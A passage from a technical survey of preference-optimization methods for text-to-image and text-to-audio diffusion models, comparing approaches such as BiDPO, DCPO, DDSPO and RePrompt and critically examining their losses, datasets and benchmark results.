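6. Give Qwen statements about the result, such as that region 1 contains a yellow lemon, and have it score each from 0 to 1. Discard the pair if the scores contradict the captions.

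The fourth step is necessary because FLUX may not have followed the original caption. The new caption describes the image FLUX actually generated.

Moving an object is harder for an image editor than recolouring it. So for changes of position, DeepSeek-V3 writes a scene layout and then alters it, and the generator CreatiLayout draws both versions. The two images may differ in more than the position of one object.

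The pipeline also limits the kinds of scene the generator is trained on. Pictures about colour, shape or texture contain one or two objects, and pictures about position or action contain exactly two, always of different kinds. Colour accounts for 46,006 of the edited images, nearly half, and action for only 3,647.

Qwen describes most of the objects, proposes the edits and checks the results, so an error in recognizing an image's contents could pass every stage. If it describes a turquoise vase as blue, it may well accept that description when it checks the pair. Liu and colleagues report no human check of the labels.

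The two images also come from different sources, except in the position data. A generator could learn to match captions in the editor's typical wording with images that have marks left by Qwen-Image-Edit. This shortcut would raise $m$, so balancing the captions would not remove it. The templates make it less likely because they give original and edited captions the same sentence structure, but the choice of colours could still reveal which caption was edited.

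### More weight on the edited region

To focus training on what an edit changed, Liu and colleagues multiply the loss by a mask $M$, which is 1 inside the bounding boxes of the edited objects and 0.5 elsewhere. Their formula multiplies the finished loss by the mask, but that loss is a single number and has no regions. The mask presumably applies to the squared errors before they are added up:

$$\sum_p M_p\,\big(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_{\theta,p}\big)^2$$

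where $p$ runs over positions in the image. If the box around an edited ball covers 10% of the picture, its share of the total weight rises from 10% to about 18%. The rest of the picture still has most of the influence, so the mask reduces the pressure to denoise unchanged areas badly under the wrong caption but does not remove it.

They leave the mask out for number and position, because judging those requires the whole picture.

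### The comparison on SDXL

The training set combined about 42,000 BiComp examples with 12,000 from VisMin, a dataset of minimally different images, to add realism. Training small add-on matrices for SDXL took 13 hours on four H100 GPUs. The table gives scores out of 100 for each version.

| Training | T2I-CompBench, overall | GenEval, overall | DPG-Bench, overall | T2I-CompBench, number of objects | GenEval, counting |
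|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.57 | 53.29 | 73.38 | 50.08 | 42 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.34 | 52.29 | 73.23 | 50.08 | 37 |
| Image pairs only | 45.58 | 53.00 | 75.70 | 39.34 | 15 |
| BiDPO without the mask | 53.10 | 60.71 | 77.53 | 59.83 | 52 |
| BiDPO with the mask | 54.37 | 62.14 | 78.84 | 59.33 | 56 |

Ordinary fine-tuning brought no improvement, so the gain doesn't come simply from showing SDXL well-captioned images. Image pairs improved colour on T2I-CompBench from 58.90 to 67.39 but made counting much worse, possibly because pictures with more objects are harder to denoise. That difference can affect a comparison between two images, but it cancels when comparing two captions of the same image.

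The image-only run may also have had a weakness that BiDPO avoids. If the original image always won, the generator could have lowered the loss by making any image with editing artifacts less likely. The paper doesn't report whether edited images also won under their own captions. An image-only run that compared the two images under each caption would separate the benefit of comparing captions from the benefit of using every example in both directions.

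The mask adds between 1.3 and 1.4 points to the overall score on each of three benchmarks, but the counting scores are a reason for caution. GenEval counting rose from 52 to 56 when the mask was added, even though the mask doesn't apply to examples about number. The same masked model scores 59 on counting in the main results, so repeated evaluations can differ by almost as much as the mask seems to contribute to counting.

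### Benchmark prompts in the training data

The largest gains in the main results are on T2I-CompBench, where BiDPO raised colour from 58.90 to 79.35, texture from 53.13 to 71.36 and shape from 46.90 to 60.47. Positions improved only from 21.23 to 23.41.

T2I-CompBench was also a source of training captions. According to the paper's main text, these captions came from the benchmark's test set, but according to the appendix, there were 5,600 of them and they came from the training set. The appendix is probably right, because the extended version of the benchmark, *T2I-CompBench++* (2023), has 700 training and 300 test prompts in each of eight categories, for a total of 5,600 training prompts and 2,400 test prompts.

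If the main text were right, the generator would have trained on pictures made from the test prompts, and its T2I-CompBench scores would be weak evidence of how well it handles new prompts. Even with the training set, it trained on prompts written in the same way as the test prompts. This may matter, because the GenEval score for putting two colours on the right objects rose only from 19 to 22, while the T2I-CompBench colour score rose by 20 points. The two tests use different prompts and scorers, so familiarity with the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

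GenEval's evaluator may also reject correct images. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on controlling image generators as they draw, used GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 of its images that the evaluator had rejected, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190. Those images came from a different system, and the audit relied on another model instead of people. Still, a generator can gain points on GenEval by drawing objects in ways its detector recognizes more easily.

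### Longer prompts and Stable Diffusion 3

GenEval 2 is a harder successor to GenEval in which a vision-language model answers a separate question about each fact in the prompt. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) describes its two summary scores, the arithmetic and geometric means of the scores for each fact. If the model scores four facts at 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.70 and the geometric mean is 0.52, because the geometric mean falls sharply when any one fact is wrong.

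On SDXL, BiDPO raised the arithmetic mean from 50.1 to 56.7 and the geometric mean from 9.1 to 10.9. The trained generator therefore gets more individual details right but still rarely satisfies a whole prompt.

Liu and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which uses a transformer in place of SDXL's older network design. They tested it only on GenEval 2, grouping the prompts by how many separate facts each contains.

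| Facts in the prompt | FLUX | SD3 Medium | SD3 Medium with BiDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 52.2 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 30.0 | 40.8 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 18.3 |
| 6 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 27.6 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 14.2 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| 9 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

The average over the eight groups rose from 14.0 to 21.6, but scores on the simplest prompts barely improved. That would be striking for a method trained on scenes of one or two objects.

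However, the columns may not use the same scoring. Every score for FLUX and the untrained model is an even whole number, as it would be if 50 prompts were each marked right or wrong. BiDPO's scores include 40.8 and 18.3, which can't arise that way. If BiDPO's images received partial credit and the others did not, much of the improvement on long prompts could come from the scoring. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

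### Judging prompt and output as one item

BiDPO only compares a matched image-caption pair with a mismatched one. An annotator could also compare two matched pairs, judging whether image 1 suits caption 1 better than image 2 suits caption 2. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) tried this kind of comparison with language models in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*. Annotators saw two different instructions, each with one response, and chose the response that better answered its own instruction.

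Their method, joint preference optimization (JPO), uses the probability of instruction $I$ and response $R$ together, $p(R,I)=p(R\mid I)\,p(I)$. The implicit reward is then

$$h(I,R)=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(R\mid I)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(R\mid I)}+\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(I)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(I)}$$

and the loss is $-\mathbb{E}[\log\sigma(h(I^w,R^w)-h(I^l,R^l))]$, with $w$ and $l$ marking the preferred and the rejected pair. If the two instructions are identical, the second term cancels and the loss becomes ordinary DPO. If they differ, the model can also lower the loss by making the preferred instruction itself more probable, which does not improve any response.

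The method suits language models because they assign probabilities to instructions as well as to responses. When the preference is between whole instruction-response pairs, the derivation of DPO has a single normalizing constant, which cancels. An image generator assigns no probability to prompts, so its normalizing constant $Z(c)$ depends on the prompt and doesn't cancel when the prompts differ. The same derivation therefore doesn't justify comparing images made from different prompts.

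The comparisons contained new information. When both responses had won, or both had lost, against alternatives for their own instructions, annotators still chose one over the other 71% of the time. In one pair where both had lost, one response suggested a bath for a dog that kept scratching, and the other declined to give a chili recipe. Annotators preferred the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question.

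Annotators agreed with each other somewhat less often when the two responses answered different instructions. Agreement fell from 69% to 62% on requests for summaries and from 70.1% to 68.8% on general questions. Bansal and colleagues also expect some pairings to make little sense, such as comparing an answer about cooking fried rice with one about stealing a neighbour's wifi.

They trained Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and had ChatGPT compare its answers with the reference answers in each dataset.

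| Training | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO | 72.9% | 75.0% |

JPO used ordinary comparisons plus a similar number of joint ones, so it had about twice as much preference data as DPO. When it was trained on the same total amount of data as DPO, split evenly between the two kinds, it still reached 71.9% on summaries, so the extra data doesn't explain most of its lead. However, ChatGPT both provided the training labels and judged the results.

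### Rejected images from other prompts

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-RPO*, compare images across prompts without asking anyone for new judgements. They take the preferred image for one prompt and compare it with the rejected images for every prompt in the same batch:

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j\omega_{ij}\log\sigma\big(k\,[s(x_i^w,c_i)-s(x_j^l,c_j)]\big)\Big],\qquad \omega_{ij}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{j'}e^{-d_{ij'}/\tau}}$$

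The distance $d_{ij}$ is small when CLIP represents the two image-prompt combinations similarly. The temperature $\tau$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Suppose the distances from a preferred image to the rejected images for its own prompt, a related prompt and an unrelated prompt are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.60. At $\tau=0.1$, the weights on these comparisons are about 0.62, 0.38 and 0.004. At $\tau=0.01$, the first comparison has over 99% of the weight, and the method is nearly Diffusion-DPO. At $\tau=5$, all three weights are close to one third.

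This loss uses several prompts but no false captions, because every rejected image keeps its own prompt. It also has the problem with $Z(c)$.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-RPO had an average ImageReward score of 0.342 on the HPSv2 prompts, above Diffusion-DPO's 0.296 but below the 0.683 from plain fine-tuning on preferred images. On SDXL, the two preference methods scored almost the same, at 1.046 and 1.049, although Diffusion-RPO had the higher HPSv2 score. Gu and colleagues used a published Diffusion-DPO model instead of training one under their own settings, so small differences are hard to attribute to the use of related prompts.

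The temperature experiment gives little support to the idea that other prompts help with general preferences. The ImageReward score was highest at a temperature of 0.01, which gives other prompts the least weight, and fell to 0.316 at a temperature of 5.

The results were different for teaching a style. For each of three styles, 10,000 images were copied, and the copies were edited into the style and marked as preferred over the originals. In the Van Gogh set, the FID from the target images fell from 31.96 at a temperature of 0.01 to 13.25 at 5. Any comparison between a preferred and a rejected image in the batch is useful here because only the preferred images have the style, whereas an attribute such as a ball being red matters only for prompts that request it.

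### Weighting by prompt words

Image pairs can also provide finer information about the text without a second caption. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Diffusion-DPO comparison but calculates which regions and timesteps should count most. For the prompt "a robot with the number 42 on its chest", one image may have won because the number is legible, although the images also differ in background and pose.

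To calculate the weights, the method adds the same noise to both images at four timesteps and measures the frozen reference model's prediction error at each location. Regions and timesteps where the two images' errors differ more get more weight. The difference is absolute, so an error of 0.1 in one image and 0.4 in the other gives 0.3 whichever image was preferred. The preference label sets the direction of the update.

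Two separately generated images differ almost everywhere, so the method next uses the preferred image's cross-attention, which links each prompt token to regions of the image. Tokens linked to regions with large error differences get higher scores, and these scores raise the weight of the regions linked to those tokens. In a controlled test, the words for the colour, shape or texture at issue received 26% to 40% more weight than comparable words.

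With $W(p)$ as the weight of location $p$ and $w_t$ as the weight of timestep $t$, the main loss is

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,w_t\sum_p \frac{W(p)}{N}\big[s_p(x^w,c)-s_p(x^l,c)\big]\Big)\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of locations and $s_p$ is the improvement in error at one of them. A second, smaller term uses the average of the two images and penalizes the generator if its prediction for that average is not closer to its prediction for the preferred image.

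On SDXL, ToPO averaged 0.617 on GenEval, compared with 0.592 for Diffusion-DPO, but the two methods were practically equal on T2I-CompBench, averaging 0.4975 and 0.4974. In a blind study, 16 participants preferred ToPO's images to Diffusion-DPO's in 63.3% of comparisons overall, 70.7% on visual appeal and 65.3% on faithfulness to the prompt. ToPO thus seems to improve appearance at least as much as prompt-following, which is consistent with its training labels, which are general preferences from Pick-a-Pic.

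Xu and colleagues also tested whether the position of the weights matters. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the GenEval average was 0.471 with equal weights, 0.493 with the calculated weights randomly shuffled, and 0.509 with the calculated weights in their original positions. More than half of the gain over equal weights remained after shuffling. Removing only the token scores lowered the average to 0.503. Each figure comes from one training run, so the evidence that the words themselves guide the training is still weak.

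## Using text to build better image pairs

Two images generated from the same prompt often follow it about equally well, so a person's preference between them may reveal little about how well either matches the prompt. Some methods therefore use text to prepare the pair, though their loss still compares two outputs. For example, a method may describe each image separately or generate the losing image from a damaged prompt.

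### A separate caption for each image

*Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models* (Saeidi, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes two criticisms of Pick-a-Pic. The first is that the winning and losing images match their shared prompt almost equally well, with average CLIPScores of 26.7 and 25.4. The second is that the prompt describes the losing image badly, so it guides the generator poorly when denoising that image. These criticisms are hard to reconcile, because a prompt that fits both images about equally can't describe one much worse than the other.

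Their method, DCPO, gives the preferred image $x^w$ its own caption $z^w$ and the losing image $x^l$ its own caption $z^l$:

$$L_{\mathrm{DCPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,T\,\omega_t\,\big[s_\theta(x^w,z^w)-s_\theta(x^l,z^l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

If the two captions are identical, DCPO is the same as Diffusion-DPO. If they differ, $Z(c)$ doesn't cancel, which is also the problem with Diffusion-RPO. According to the appendix, better captions help by increasing a quantity $M$, but a larger $M$ raises the loss as the paper writes it, so the support for DCPO comes from its experiments.

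Saeidi and colleagues tried three ways of obtaining the captions:

- **Captioning.** A vision-language model sees each image together with the original prompt and describes it in one sentence.
- **Perturbation.** The winner keeps the original prompt. DIPPER, a language model trained to paraphrase, rewords that prompt for the loser. This avoids the cost of captioning.
- **Hybrid.** The vision-language model captions both images, and DIPPER then rewords the loser's caption.

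The Pick-Double Caption dataset began as 20,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic. Removing ties and prompts that were very short or very long left about 17,000. Two large vision-language models, LLaVA-1.6-34B and Emu2, then each captioned both images in every pair, or about 34,000 images per model. The training runs used eight A100 GPUs.

### Where the wider gap comes from

With LLaVA's captions, the CLIPScore gap between winner and loser rose from 1.3 to 4.3. The images did not change, so the increase must come from the text.

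| Text | CLIPScore with the winning image | CLIPScore with the losing image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 26.74 | 25.41 | 1.33 |
| LLaVA caption, written with the prompt in view | 30.85 | 26.48 | 4.37 |
| LLaVA caption, written from the image alone | 29.04 | 28.29 | 0.75 |
| Emu2 caption, written with the prompt in view | 25.44 | 22.64 | 2.80 |
| Emu2 caption, written from the image alone | 25.18 | 24.88 | 0.30 |

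When LLaVA described the images without seeing the prompt, the gap shrank to 0.75. The gap is wider with the prompt partly because the losing image then gets a worse description (26.48 instead of 28.29). LLaVA probably copies details from the prompt that the losing image doesn't contain. Emu2 also saw the prompt, and its captions fit the losing images less well than the original prompts did, which made the problem in the second complaint worse.

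A wider gap may therefore mean that the losing captions have become less accurate, not that the pairs have become more informative about the images. Yet Saeidi and colleagues got better results from the captions LLaVA wrote when given the prompt. Training on its other captions gave results close to ordinary Diffusion-DPO on several measures.

### Rejecting an image under its own caption

Accurate captions for losing images create a problem for the training loss. Suppose the prompt is "three dogs on a beach", the winner shows three dogs and the loser shows two. Diffusion-DPO trains the generator to denoise the two-dog image worse under "three dogs on a beach", which is useful. With an accurate caption, DCPO trains it to denoise the same image worse under "two dogs on a beach", even though the generator should draw that image for that prompt. BiDPO treats the image and its accurate caption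 as a match and rewards the pairing.

Training on this pair is not necessarily harmful. If both captions are accurate, the images match their text equally well and differ mostly in appearance. The generator then learns to draw two dogs more attractively, or at least to avoid the look of that particular image of them. But it can no longer learn from the pair that two dogs are wrong when the prompt asks for three.

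Caption errors are more harmful for the winning image than for the losing one. If the captioner wrongly says that the losing image contains three dogs, training on the pair has the same effect as it would with the original prompt. If it mentions a dog that is missing from the winning image, the generator learns to leave out things that the text requests. The higher CLIPScores suggest that LLaVA's captions for winners were fairly good.

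### Results on Stable Diffusion 2.1

The table shows which text accompanied each image in training, followed by the scores. ImageReward scores are normalized. The reworded texts in the last two rows come from DIPPER's medium setting. HPSv2.1 is an updated version of HPSv2.

| Text with the winner | Text with the loser | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | CLIPScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
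| No preference training | | 20.30 | 25.17 | 55.8 | 26.84 | 0.478 |
| Prompt (Diffusion-DPO) | Prompt | 20.36 | 25.10 | 56.4 | 26.98 | 0.486 |
| Winner's caption (Diffusion-DPO) | Winner's caption | 20.40 | 25.19 | 56.6 | 27.10 | 0.496 |
| Prompt | Reworded prompt | 20.28 | 25.42 | 54.2 | 26.98 | 0.491 |
| Winner's caption | Loser's caption | 20.46 | 25.10 | 56.5 | 27.00 | 0.497 |
| Winner's caption | Reworded loser's caption | 20.57 | 25.62 | 58.2 | 27.13 | 0.510 |
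| Winner's caption | Reworded winner's caption | 20.59 | 25.73 | 58.5 | 27.12 | 0.501 |

Saeidi and colleagues' main result is for the hybrid version, in the second-to-last row. It raised PickScore from 20.36 to 20.57 and GenEval from 0.486 to 0.510, compared with Diffusion-DPO on the original prompts.

LLaVA's captions average 32 tokens, twice as many as the prompts, so the longer text might explain the gain. As a control, Saeidi and colleagues ran Diffusion-DPO with the winner's LLaVA caption for both images. This produced about two fifths of the hybrid's GenEval gain and four fifths of its small CLIPScore gain, but only a fifth of its PickScore gain. In the same control, Emu2's captions, which average 8 tokens, gave the same GenEval score as LLaVA's, so length itself doesn't seem to matter much.

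The control also directly tests the method's central idea. When the loser received its own caption instead of the winner's, PickScore rose by 0.06, but HPSv2.1, ImageReward and CLIPScore fell slightly and GenEval barely changed. Most of the improvement came later, from rewording the loser's text. In the last row, the losing image has a paraphrase of the winner's caption instead of its own, and the results are about as good as the hybrid's, so DCPO's gains don't come from describing the losing image correctly.

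It is unclear why a paraphrase should help. DIPPER rewords only the losers' captions, so the generator may learn to denoise badly whenever a caption is in DIPPER's style, as could happen with edited captions in TDPO. This might even protect the generator, because some of the damage from the negative term would affect prompts with wording that users rarely type. Rewording the winners' captions too would test this explanation.

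Some of the gain may also come from differences between training runs. Raising $\beta$ from 500 to 1,000 in the hybrid method lowered GenEval from 0.521 to 0.490, while 2,500 gave 0.504. The drop of 0.031 is larger than the hybrid's reported lead of 0.024 over Diffusion-DPO. Almost all of the hybrid's GenEval improvement over the untrained model came from counting, which rose from 0.35 to 0.54, while its score for positions fell from 0.09 to 0.05. Diffusion-KTO, which needs no captions, reached 0.501 on GenEval.

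On 1,632 prompts, GPT-4o chose the hybrid's images over Diffusion-DPO's in 58% of cases overall and in 66% for visual appeal. It also judged which image fitted the text better, but Saeidi and colleagues don't claim a win on that question. This would make sense if comparing images under their own captions mainly teaches the model about appearance.

### How far apart the captions should be

Saeidi and colleagues also report that a wider gap between captions helps only up to a point. They varied the gap with DIPPER's setting for how many words to change. The hybrid's HPSv2.1 score fell from 25.70 at the weak setting to 25.62 at medium and 25.43 at strong. GenEval fell from 0.510 at medium to 0.499 at strong, but it rose from 0.501 to 0.511 when DIPPER reworded the winner's caption instead. PickScore stayed level, and CLIPScore was highest at the strong setting. The evidence for a threshold is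 therefore mostly the drop in HPSv2.1.

The three perturbation settings may not produce captions that differ much in meaning. The paper describes strong perturbation as changing most of the content, but for one example caption, the weak setting gives "a vivid circular stained-glass art" and the strong setting gives "a colorful, round stained-glass design", which mean nearly the same thing.

Rewording did much more harm with Emu2's short captions. In those runs, ImageReward ended between 49.7 and 53.8, below the untrained model's 55.8, and HPSv2.1 dropped from 25.2 to between 21.2 and 23.4. Changing a few words in an eight-token caption may leave almost nothing that describes the image. GenEval stayed near 0.50, so a developer watching only that test would have missed the decline.

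### Losing sounds from altered captions

Changing the text can also change the losing output. Majumder, Hung and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tango 2* for Tango, a diffusion model that generates sound from a description. They selected 14,000 varied captions from AudioCaps, a dataset of captioned recordings, and had GPT-4 write five altered versions of each. For captions with words such as "before" or "then", GPT-4 also reordered, added or removed events. For example, it might change "a dog barks, then a car passes" to "a car passes, then a dog barks".

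Tango generated one clip from the original caption and another from the altered one. Majumder and colleagues added both clips to the dataset under the original caption, with the second as the loser, and discarded the altered text. They made other pairs without altering the caption, by generating four clips from it and choosing the best as the winner. They trained with the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss. The resulting model did better than Tango and a competing generator, AudioLDM2, on automatic measures and in human ratings.

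The altered caption never enters the loss, so the generator can't learn to reject it by its wording, as it could in caption-pair training. But the two clips can differ in ways unrelated to the alteration, and a mistake in the text can produce a wrong label. If GPT-4 changes the wording but not the meaning, or if the change doesn't affect Tango's output, the "losing" clip may be as good as the winner. Tango may also fail on the original caption, which makes the winner a bad example.

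To catch such cases, Majumder and colleagues scored every clip against the original caption with CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP for sound. They kept a pair only if the winner matched the caption well, and clearly better than the loser did. They also required the loser to reach a minimum score, so that it would be a near miss rather than unrelated noise. This filter costs less than hiring human listeners, but the pairs can be no more reliable than CLAP. If CLAP shares CLIP's weakness with rearranged words, it will be least reliable on pairs that differ in the order of events.

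The same model generated both clips, so the altered caption accounts for more of the difference between them than it did in Xian and colleagues' Diffusion-DPO baseline, where the preferred and rejected outputs came from different generators.

### Using the damaged prompt at every denoising step

In *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) also generate losing images from damaged prompts, but they keep the damaged prompts for training. They object that Diffusion-DPO's training target, the noise added to a finished image, doesn't reflect the steps the model takes to generate one.

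Their method, DDSPO, replaces the added noise with predictions from the reference model. For the winner, the target is the reference model's prediction under the full prompt $c$. For the loser, it is the prediction under the damaged prompt $c^-$, which we can write as $e^- = \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t^l,t,c^-)$. The generator in training always receives the full prompt:

$$\begin{aligned}L = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\,&\|e^- - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^l,t,c)\|^2 - \|e^- - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t^l,t,c)\|^2\\ &- \|\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t^w,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t^w,t,c)\|^2\,\big]\Big)\Big]\end{aligned}$$

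The first line rewards the generator when its prediction is further from the damaged prediction than the reference model's is. The second line penalizes any change in the generator's predictions on the winning image. The noisy inputs are still made by adding noise to finished images, so only the targets follow the model's own denoising.

As an invented example, suppose each prediction is a single number, and the reference model predicts 0.50 for the losing image under the full prompt and 0.40 under the damaged one. If training moves the full-prompt prediction to 0.52, its squared distance from 0.40 grows from 0.0100 to 0.0144, a gain of 0.0044. If the prediction for the winning image also moves by 0.02, the penalty is 0.0004, which leaves a margin of 0.0040.

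Training thus pushes the generator away from the images it would produce if part of the prompt were missing. As with TDPO, the effect may resemble classifier-free guidance.

The penalty doesn't limit this movement. If both predictions move by 0.04 instead of 0.02, the gain is 0.0096 and the penalty is 0.0016, so the margin doubles to 0.0080. As long as the predictions for both images shift together, moving further keeps lowering the loss, although the logistic function makes each further step lower it by less. Kim and colleagues trained for only 100 updates, with 2,048 examples in each.

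The damaged prompts came from randomly deleting 40% to 70% of the tokens in 200,000 user-written prompts. This requires no captioner or language model. All three models in the table started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and both preference methods used the same image pairs.

| Training | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.425 | 0.315 | 13.05 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.484 | 0.372 | 18.02 |
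| DDSPO | 0.505 | 0.382 | 16.39 |

Ordinary Diffusion-DPO achieves about three quarters of DDSPO's gain on GenEval and a larger share of its gain on T2I-CompBench, so most of the benefit comes from the image pairs and less from the new targets. However, another table in the paper lists DDSPO's T2I-CompBench score as 0.372, which would leave it no advantage over Diffusion-DPO on that test. FID got worse with both methods, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to the difference between the training images and the reference photographs.

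The method also worked on stronger generators. Without human preference labels, it raised the GenEval score from 0.523 to 0.605 on SDXL and from 0.712 to 0.738 on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The SDXL score is close to those of two methods that rely on human annotation, which scored 0.611 and 0.590.

Random deletion can remove unimportant words. If it removes only "highly detailed" from a prompt about a red ball, the losing image may follow the original prompt perfectly, but Diffusion-DPO would still push the model away from that image. In DDSPO, the reference model would make nearly the same prediction from the full and damaged prompts, so the push away from the damaged prompt's prediction would be weak. The size of the update therefore depends on how much the deletion mattered, at least as measured by the reference model's predictions. This follows from the formula, but the paper doesn't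 test it separately.

Kim and colleagues also had the language model LLaMA3-8B rewrite prompts to make them worse. Rewrites meant to damage prompt-following gave a GenEval score of 0.485, below the 0.505 from random deletion. Rewrites meant to make the images uglier gave the best HPSv2 score, 27.51 against 27.28. So the kind of damage affects what the generator learns, but rewriting with a language model doesn't always work better than random deletion.

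Half of the image generation may be unnecessary. Kim and colleagues tested a version in which they generated only the winning images. For the losing side, they added noise to a winning image from an unrelated prompt and still computed the target with a damaged prompt. This version scored 0.489 on GenEval, slightly above Diffusion-DPO with the full set of pairs. The losing image seems to matter less here than the damaged prompt, probably because a very noisy image retains little of the original and the prompt largely determines the prediction.

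When human comparisons are available, DDSPO can use them instead of damaged prompts. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the generator on winning Pick-a-Pic images and another on losing ones, and took the targets from the two copies. On SDXL this gave an HPSv2 score of 29.09, compared with 28.55 for Diffusion-DPO. The version with damaged prompts and no human labels scored 28.78.

### Critiques that become edits

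A damaged prompt makes the losing image worse. Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*, instead try to improve an existing image and use the original as the loser. Their method, RPO, starts with a generated image and its prompt:

1. LLaVA-Critic, a vision-language model trained to evaluate images and text, writes a critique of how the image departs from the prompt.
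2. Another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, turns the critique into two or three editing instructions of at most eight words each.
3. ControlNet, which generates an image under the control of another image, makes the edit. It receives the original picture as its control and the prompt plus the instructions as its text.
4. A reward model scores both images, and the higher-scoring one becomes the winner.
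5. The generator trains on the pairs with Diffusion-DPO.

The fourth step is essential because only about 60% of the edited images scored above the originals on ImageReward. If an edited image scores lower, it becomes the loser of the pair. A mistaken critique can therefore lead to a bad edit and still produce a correct label, as long as the reward model scores the edit below the original. But if the critique wrongly calls for a second dog and the edited image scores higher, the generator learns to add dogs that aren't in the prompt.

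The reason for a preference is clearer when an edit leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Zhao and colleagues found that InstructPix2Pix, an earlier editing model, either failed to make fine changes or distorted the image, while ControlNet preserved more of the original. As with BiDPO's edited images, a generator could learn to recognize traces of the editing model. Those traces are a weaker cue in RPO because the edited image loses about 40% of the time.

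A written critique seems to help, but this depends on which model writes it. GPT-4o wrote better editing instructions directly from the image than after writing its own critique, and it wrote the best ones when given a critique from LLaVA-Critic. "Better" here means that the resulting edits scored higher on a reward model (ImageReward, HPSv2 or PickScore).

Zhao and colleagues then added 100,000 RPO pairs to models already trained on Pick-a-Pic:

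| Model and training pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untrained | 20.33 | 0.173 | 0.2622 |
| 100,000 human-labelled | 20.66 | 0.278 | 0.2650 |
| 200,000 human-labelled | 20.74 | 0.364 | 0.2657 |
| 100,000 human-labelled, then 100,000 RPO | 20.75 | 0.440 | 0.2663 |
| SDXL, untrained | 21.74 | 0.847 | 0.2692 |
| 100,000 human-labelled | 21.92 | 0.918 | 0.2706 |
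| 100,000 human-labelled, then 100,000 RPO | 21.89 | 0.935 | 0.2707 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the RPO pairs helped about as much as another 100,000 human-labelled pairs when measured by PickScore, and more when measured by ImageReward. But Zhao and colleagues also used ImageReward to check the edits, so a gain on it may partly reflect its biases. On SDXL, the changes were tiny, PickScore fell slightly, and the researchers saw no significant general improvement in visual quality.

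RPO needs no human labels for the new pairs and no further images from the generator, but each pair requires two vision-language models, an editing model and a reward model. The experiments don't show how much the critique contributes to the trained generator. A useful comparison would be a generator trained on another 100,000 unedited Pick-a-Pic pairs, labelled by the same reward model, so that only the source of the images differed.

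## Training the prompt rewriter and the generator

A prompt rewriter can learn from the images generated from its prompts, unlike the language models in the previous section, which wrote captions, paraphrases and damaged prompts without learning from the resulting images. A score for each image shows whether the rewriter's wording helped, and developers can use that score to train the rewriter alone or together with the generator.

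### A trained rewriter with a frozen generator

Promptist, from *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), was an early system of this kind. Its developers fine-tuned a language model on examples, then trained it further with proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method from which GRPO descends. Each token the model chose counted as an action, and an episode ended when the model finished its rewrite.

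Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RePrompt*, use GRPO instead. Their rewriter is Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and their generator is FLUX.1-dev, whose weights stay fixed. For each request, the rewriter produces four answers, each with some reasoning about the scene followed by a new prompt. FLUX draws an image from each prompt, and three rewards make up the score:

- The image reward is the average of an ImageReward score and a rating from the vision-language model GPT-4V.
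- The format reward is +1 if the answer follows the required layout and −1 otherwise.
- The length reward is +1 if the new prompt has between 15 and 77 tokens and −1 otherwise, because image generators limit the length of their prompts.

Wu and colleagues scale these rewards to equal variance and add them. Once all four answers have the right format and length, the format and length rewards are the same for the whole group and cancel from the comparison. Neither depends on the meaning of the prompt, so only the image reward can penalize a rewrite that changes the request.

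The training data consisted of 9,000 prompts built from templates like those in GenEval. Wu and colleagues used 8,000 for supervised fine-tuning and 1,000 for reinforcement learning, and training took about six hours on eight A100 GPUs. These are GenEval scores for FLUX with different rewriters:

| Rewriter | Overall | Counting | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
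| GPT-4, untrained | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, supervised fine-tuning only | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning only | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, both (RePrompt) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Much of the improvement in positions comes from rewriting itself, since GPT-4 reached 0.51 without training for the task. But the untrained rewriters made counting worse, and only the fully trained rewriter did better than no rewriter.

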